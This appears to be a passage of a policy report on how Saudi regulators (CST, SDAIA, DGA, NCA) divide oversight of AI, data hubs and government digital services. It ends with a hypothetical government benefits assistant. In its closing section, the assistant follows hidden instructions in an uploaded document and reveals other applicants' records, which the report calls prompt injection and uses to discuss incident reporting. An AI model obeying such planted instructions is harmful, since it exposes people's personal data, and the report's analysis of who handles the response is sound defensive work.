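On 14 April 2025, CST published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. The draft would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi Arabia under foreign law. Lawyers call a facility that holds data on these terms a "data embassy", because foreign law applies there somewhat as it might in an embassy.

A hub could be a whole data centre or a physically separate part of one. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) describe three types of hub.

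| Type | Who runs it | Whose data it holds | Whose law applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private hub | A foreign government, the "guest country" | The guest country's | The guest country's | An agreement between the two states |
| Extended hub | An outside operator | The operator's or its subscribers' | The guest country's | An agreement between the two states and one with the operator |
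| Virtual hub | An approved provider based in Saudi Arabia | Its customers' | That of the approved foreign state where the customer is based | Saudi approval of the provider and the foreign state |

Private hubs would have the strongest protection, including diplomatic-style privileges and immunities for their staff. CMS finds the draft unclear on whether extended hubs would get the same treatment. Saudi authorities could still enter a private hub in an emergency, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025).

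The virtual hub is the largest departure from present practice, because a Saudi company would run it without any treaty between Saudi Arabia and the foreign state. The customer's content would come under the foreign state's exclusive jurisdiction, according to Pinsent Masons. If a French bank stored its records in a virtual hub, for example, and Saudi Arabia had approved France for this purpose, a French court could order the provider to disclose the records, and Saudi authorities would help enforce the final order. Bird & Bird's *KSA* points out that Saudi authorities could still step in if they saw a threat to the kingdom's vital interests.

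The Saudi cabinet could also end an agreement or withdraw an approval to protect national security, or if diplomatic relations broke down. Existing privileges in a private or extended hub would then continue for as long as the agreement between the states provided. Virtual hubs would have a transition period, which Al Tamimi gives as 120 days in one example. That is a short time to move a large company's data and systems to another country, so the promise that foreign law would apply would be worth most to customers from states with stable relations with Saudi Arabia.

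#### Who would supervise the hubs

The draft leaves supervision to a "competent authority" that the cabinet would choose later. This authority would approve operators and providers, coordinate agreements, check compliance and recommend when to change or end an arrangement. CMS names CST and SDAIA as possible candidates.

CST is the more natural choice to supervise a hub's buildings and companies, because it already registers data centres and cloud providers. But SDAIA supervises the PDPL, and a hub would put some personal data in the kingdom under another country's privacy rules. CST would therefore need SDAIA's help to determine which data is inside a hub and which is outside. If SDAIA supervised hubs instead, both bodies would have to inspect many of the same data centres.

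#### An AI law in name only

The draft sets rules on where data can be held, whose law applies to it and which courts have power over it. According to CMS, it uses the term "AI" only in its title and otherwise refers to "advanced technologies". CMS concludes that the draft does not propose a framework for regulating AI, and CMS's *Technology and Data* (2026) describes it mainly as data infrastructure legislation. Al Tamimi, by contrast, had described it as a law on artificial intelligence two days after its publication.

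The title still makes some commercial sense, because AI companies need large data centres and foreign customers may hesitate to put sensitive data in a country whose courts could demand access to it. Clyde & Co calls regulating infrastructure first a "bottom-up approach".

According to Computer Weekly, some analysts also expected in 2025 that hubs under foreign law would help the kingdom obtain advanced AI chips that American export controls blocked it from buying. Nvidia then agreed to ship 18,000 advanced chips to the Public Investment Fund before the law had passed. They were the first part of a five-year plan for several hundred thousand chips using 500 megawatts, more than the kingdom's entire data centre capacity at the end of 2025. The deal weakens the case for the law as a way to get chips, but not as a way to attract foreign customers.

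The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, but the draft does not appear to have become law, so companies cannot yet rely on its protections. Chambers and Partners reported in February 2026 that the government had not issued it, and CMS's guide from spring 2026 also lists it as a draft. There have been no reports of its adoption since.

### CST's guidance on AI

CST moved further into SDAIA's field on 27 July 2026, when it published an Awareness Guide for AI Adoption in Technology Companies. The guide is for executives and product managers, and covers AI agents and the use of AI in a company's internal work and in the products it sells. CST asks companies to assess their readiness in five areas: business context, data, infrastructure, skills and organisational culture. They can then choose suitable projects and decide which gaps to close first (CST, 2026).

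CST justifies the guide by citing its role as regulator of the technology sector. The announcement does not mention SDAIA, which had launched its own risk management framework 13 days earlier. The two documents are compatible, since CST's is mainly about whether a company can make good use of AI and SDAIA's is about what could go wrong. A software company could use CST's guide to choose a project and SDAIA's framework to decide whether the project is safe enough to release. CST's guide would be more useful if it explained how the two fit together, which companies have to work out for themselves.

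Testing could become another area of overlap. CST already has a regulatory sandbox for emerging technologies, though its 2023 list of target technologies did not include AI. SDAIA's draft Responsible AI Policy would create a sandbox specifically for AI. If SDAIA adopts the policy, a company with an AI system for managing mobile networks might reasonably apply to either regulator, or need approval from both.

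## AI in government services, and how the regulators coordinate

DGA also has a say when a ministry wants to use AI, because it regulates the state's digital services. SDAIA has drafted a policy that would have agencies consider AI in those services. The two bodies' responsibilities therefore overlap in the daily work of almost every ministry.

### What DGA controls

DGA's main instrument is a regulatory framework made up of principles, policies, standards and user guides. DGA announced its board's approval of the framework on 1 August 2021, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's Digital Government Authority approves first regulatory framework* (2021). Saudipedia's *Digital Government Regulatory Framework* (2025) puts the approval exactly a year later, which is probably an error.

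The framework has eight principles. One is the "once-only" principle, under which an agency should not ask people for data they have already given the state. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Digital Authority Approves Regulatory Framework of Digital Govt* reported that the level below the principles is a Digital Government Policy with five parts, covering governance, shared platforms, services and skills, users' needs, and technology. AI fits best under the technology part, which deals with how agencies adopt new technologies and is meant to lead to separate policies on emerging ones.

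According to Saudipedia, the framework also applies to private firms that develop or operate government systems, so contractors, and not only the ministries that hire them, must meet DGA's standards.

DGA also regulates digital identity and the government cloud, both areas where SDAIA runs major systems, such as the Nafath sign-in service. In principle, this gives SDAIA an outside regulator for some of its systems, but not for its use of personal data.

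DGA's remit extends to digital procurement and licensing frameworks, according to DGA Group, and to the government's digital marketplace platform. DGA also sought comments until 14 August 2026 on draft Enterprise Architecture Implementation Controls. An enterprise architecture is a plan of an organisation's systems and data and how they support its work. The draft would require each agency to appoint a Chief Enterprise Architect with a team, follow a national method and align its technology spending with national requirements.

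An agency buying an AI system would have to fit it into that plan, but the controls are not about AI. They are the only Digital Government Authority document among the nine Saudi instruments that DGA Group lists for 2026, and the authority does not appear to have published guidance specifically on AI.

In January 2024, SDAIA issued guidelines on generative AI for government entities, which set out principles for using these tools with government data and in critical decisions. The guidelines give agencies' data offices a role in overseeing ethical and legal issues, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published SDAIA Generative Artificial Intelligence Guidelines for Optimal Adoption in Government Entities*.

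### How DGA and SDAIA measure agencies

DGA scores agencies as well as regulating them. Its broadest measurement is Qiyas (Arabic for "measurement"), a yearly review of agencies' digital transformation.

The Digital Experience Maturity Index is narrower and measures what users encounter. In 2026 it assessed 59 platforms on user satisfaction, user experience, complaints handling, and technologies and tools. The overall score was 87.06%, which DGA classes as "Advanced", according to the Bahraini news site GDN Online.

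DGA comes closest to measuring AI in its Emerging Technologies Adoption Readiness Index, which covers agencies' technical, organisational and innovative readiness, according to Islamic University of Madinah's *Emerging Technologies Adoption Index* (2026). The score rose from 74.69% in 2025 to 76.04% in 2026, Zawya's *Saudi government agencies continue advancing in emerging technologies adoption* reported. Some of that small rise may come from the increase in participating agencies from 49 to 54.

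Middle East AI News' *76% of Saudi government now ready for emerging tech deployment* treats the score as the share of agencies that are ready. That can't be right, because 41 of 54 agencies would be 75.93% and 42 would be 77.78%. According to the site, DGA's report covers generative AI, agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision), robotics and the Internet of Things. A single score for all of these is a poor measure of AI readiness, because an agency with excellent networked sensors and no experience of language models could score as well as one with the opposite strengths.

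SDAIA launched a separate National AI Index in July 2025 to assess how ready agencies are for AI. More than 180 representatives took part in the first cycle, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia launches AI readiness index to accelerate government tech transformation* (2025). Agencies may well have to describe the same staff and systems to both DGA and SDAIA, unless the two share what they collect.

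### The draft AI-First Policy

SDAIA opened its draft AI-First Policy for public comment at the end of June 2026, as the Saudi news site Sada reported, and the consultation closed on 28 July. No report of its adoption has appeared since.

Despite its name, the policy would only encourage public bodies to consider AI when they develop services, operations and initiatives, provided that AI proves suitable and worthwhile. DGA Group calls this making AI the "default consideration". A ministry would have to ask whether AI could help, but it could still decide not to use it.

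That reading fits the draft's principles, which include "value before technology", gradual adoption and data sovereignty. According to Sada, SDAIA wants agencies to move beyond trials and token uses of AI to uses whose effects they can measure. The draft's three pillars are strategy and rules; the staff, data and infrastructure an agency needs; and practical results, including service quality and users' experience.

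The policy would apply to public bodies. It would only recommend that private companies, and companies in which the state owns shares, draw on it for their internal policies.

Neither Sada's account nor DGA Group's summary mentions a role for the Digital Government Authority, though the full draft may. The omission is surprising because the policy would influence how agencies design services and plan purchases, and the authority already sets rules for both.

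| An agency's task | What DGA asks | What SDAIA asks |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a service | Follow digital government policies and standards | Consider AI (draft) |
| Planning purchases | Follow digital procurement rules; fit the national architecture (draft) | Consider AI in purchasing and contracts (draft) |
| Organising staff | Appoint a Chief Enterprise Architect and team (draft) | Involve the data office in overseeing AI tools (guidance); consider AI in workforce planning (draft) |
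| Measuring results | Qiyas and the two DGA indexes | National AI Index; measure AI's effect on services (draft) |

Few of these requirements contradict each other. A service can follow DGA's design standards and use AI where it helps. The main drawback is likely to be duplicated work, with the architect's team and the data office both reviewing the same project and reporting on it separately.

An agency that studies an AI system and rejects it as poor value has done what the draft policy asks. But if an index gives agencies more credit for systems in use than for good decisions, that agency could score lower than one that bought a system it didn't need. According to Zawya, DGA's governor presented the 2026 readiness results as evidence that agencies were moving from experiments to real use. That is a reasonable aim, but agencies may take it as a signal to deploy AI wherever they can.

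DGA and SDAIA could remove much of the duplication by accepting one set of evidence for both indexes. A clause in the final AI-First Policy on how the policy relates to DGA's standards would also help.

### The National Regulatory Committee

CST and other regulators have worked together in the National Regulatory Committee since 2020. According to its 2023 report, the committee looks for digital issues that cross their remits, studies gaps in the rules, recommends changes and plans how to carry them out.

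The report lists ten members, with CST's governor in the chair. DGA sends its governor, while SDAIA sends the head of its strategy management office. The other seven come from the regulators of:

- capital markets
- tax and customs
- land transport
- competition
- media
- civil aviation
- electricity

MCIT and NCA are not on the list. MCIT's absence matters less because its minister chairs CST's board and apparently DGA's, while NCA's security rules affect nearly every digital issue the committee might take up.

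Between 2021 and 2023 the committee studied nine subjects: cloud computing, connected cars, technology for regulators, the integration of geographic data, data sharing and monetization, drones, intellectual property in emerging technologies, fair competition in data, and digital advertising. Several of these bear on AI, though none was about AI itself. For the 2023 studies the committee interviewed more than 20 bodies, made comparisons with more than 11 countries and reviewed at least 12 regulatory instruments, including the PDPL.

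SDAIA later issued its own policy on one of these subjects, the Data Monetization Policy of June 2026. The committee's study may have influenced it, but no public evidence links the two.

The committee turned to AI through a survey aimed at more than 900 government and private organisations. The report does not give the number that replied, so the survey's findings could rest on far fewer. They pointed to four risks from the growth of AI:

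- the security of AI in self-driving cars
- the use and privacy of data
- algorithmic bias and other ethical problems
- rapid change in how governments regulate the AI market

The committee then planned detailed studies in 2024 of the regulatory problems that AI creates, but it does not seem to have published any. CST's *The National Regulatory Committee holds its periodic meeting to enhance digital regulations* (2024) shows that the committee was still active at the end of that year. The studies may exist as internal papers, and they could have influenced SDAIA's burst of AI policies in 2026. But unless they are published, a company can't tell whether the regulators have agreed on who should handle what.

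The committee also has limited power to settle disputes, because its stated tasks are to study, recommend and coordinate, and don't include ruling on disagreements between members. If DGA and SDAIA each insisted on its own readiness index, the committee could recommend merging the two indexes but apparently could not order it.

### Shared board seats

The regulators can also coordinate through their boards. DGA's board includes the communications minister and NCA's governor, whose organizations are not on the committee, and SDAIA's president, who is more senior than SDAIA's representative on the committee.

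SDAIA can raise objections with DGA more easily than DGA can with SDAIA. SDAIA's president can object to a DGA standard before DGA's board approves it. DGA has no known seat on SDAIA's board, so it would have to rely on the communications minister to raise its concerns about something like the AI-First Policy.

Officials also work together abroad. The minister was due to lead the Saudi delegation to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, and SDAIA's president was due to join it, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026).

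### NCA's draft guidelines on AI security

NCA opened a consultation on its AI Cybersecurity Guidelines on 5 July 2026, with comments due a month later. The guidelines address every organisation in the kingdom that uses AI or plans to, and they cover generative and agentic AI (NCA, 2026). Their four main subjects are cybersecurity governance, defence, resilience, and third parties such as suppliers.

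The last of these matters for government because a ministry that buys an AI system depends on the security of the firm that built it and of any outside model or tool the firm uses.

NCA and SDAIA have coordinated at least on how they define AI. NCA's *Draft of AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026) cites SDAIA's AI Adoption Framework and website in its definitions of AI systems, generative AI and agentic AI. If the two bodies used different definitions, one could treat a product as AI while the other treated it as ordinary software.

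The document's legal standing is slightly unclear. NCA calls it guidelines, and DGA Group describes it as non-binding. But the cover of the Arabic version also carries the English title "AI Cybersecurity Controls", and NCA normally uses "controls" for requirements it expects organisations to meet. The title may be left over from an earlier draft or a template, or it could mean that NCA considered making the rules mandatory. NCA's *AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026) explains that the authority's mandate includes monitoring compliance with its controls, so NCA could check whether organisations complied with binding rules.

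### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a Saudi software firm sells a ministry an AI assistant that answers people's questions about their benefit applications. The assistant reads names, identity numbers and income records, and it runs on another company's commercial cloud in Riyadh.

#### Binding rules

1. **DGA: the design of the service.** The ministry has to design the assistant to DGA's policies and standards, which also apply to the firm as the developer. According to vision2030.pages.dev, an unofficial site and a weak source, DGA's policies tell agencies to account for SDAIA's privacy rules and NCA's security rules when they design services, and to choose a cloud in line with CST's rules. If that is right, the ministry can use DGA's policies as a starting point for finding the other regulators' requirements.

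2. **CST: the cloud.** The cloud company must register with CST in a class that allows it to hold this kind of data. Class C would probably not be enough, because the only government data it covers is public data. The firm itself probably needs no CST licence, but CST's limits on moving government data abroad could change how it builds the assistant. If the assistant sent each question to a model on a foreign server, applicants' records could leave the kingdom with it. The safest choice is a model that runs on the Riyadh cloud.

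3. **SDAIA: the personal data.** The PDPL applies because the assistant processes personal data. The ministry and the firm need to agree who may see the records, what the firm may keep and how they will report a leak within 72 hours. The firm shouldn't assume that it can train its next product on people's conversations with this one. SDAIA's rules on classifying and sharing government data apply to the ministry as well.

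4. **NCA: security.** The ministry and the cloud company must meet NCA's existing cybersecurity controls. These were not written only for AI, but they still apply to the accounts, networks and stored data that the assistant uses. NCA has also consulted on a document that classifies cybersecurity violations and sets penalties for them, according to NCA.

#### Guidance and drafts

Several other documents cover the assistant without binding the firm or the ministry at present.

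| Document | Body | Standing | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI guidelines for government | SDAIA | Guidance | Principles for government data and critical decisions |
| National AI Risk Management Framework | SDAIA | Guidance | A method for listing, scoring and treating risks |
| Awareness Guide for AI Adoption | CST | Guidance | A readiness check for the firm |
| AI Cybersecurity Guidelines | NCA | Draft guidance | Security practices for AI systems |
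| Enterprise Architecture Implementation Controls | DGA | Draft | A place for the assistant in the ministry's architecture |
| AI-First Policy | SDAIA | Draft | A reason for the ministry to consider AI at all |
| Responsible AI Policy | SDAIA | Draft | Registration for the firm and a risk tier for the assistant |

CST's guide states that it is not binding and that companies remain responsible for obeying the relevant laws. The ministry could still bind the firm to any of this guidance through the contract, for instance by requiring a completed risk assessment before launch.

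Gowling WLG points out that SDAIA's risk framework sets no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. The ministry would therefore have to decide for itself how often the assistant may give a wrong answer about someone's benefits, and how to test the assistant.

The Responsible AI Policy would change the firm's position most, because it would require the firm to get SDAIA's approval before launch if the assistant counted as high-risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Responsible AI Policy* lists the responses to the draft as still being processed.

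#### If something goes wrong

Suppose an applicant uploads a document containing hidden instructions to show other people's records, and the assistant follows them. Security specialists call this prompt injection, a term NCA's draft defines. The ministry would have to report the leak to SDAIA under the PDPL and would probably have to deal with NCA as well, since NCA sets the rules for responding to cyber incidents. If the incident was serious, the draft Responsible AI Policy would require a second report to SDAIA.

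CST might become involved if the cloud company was at fault, and DGA might see complaints about the service in its next index. SDAIA would want to know whose data had leaked, while NCA would want to know how the attack worked and whether other agencies were exposed. These questions overlap enough to justify a joint investigation, but there appears to be no published rule on which regulator should lead it.
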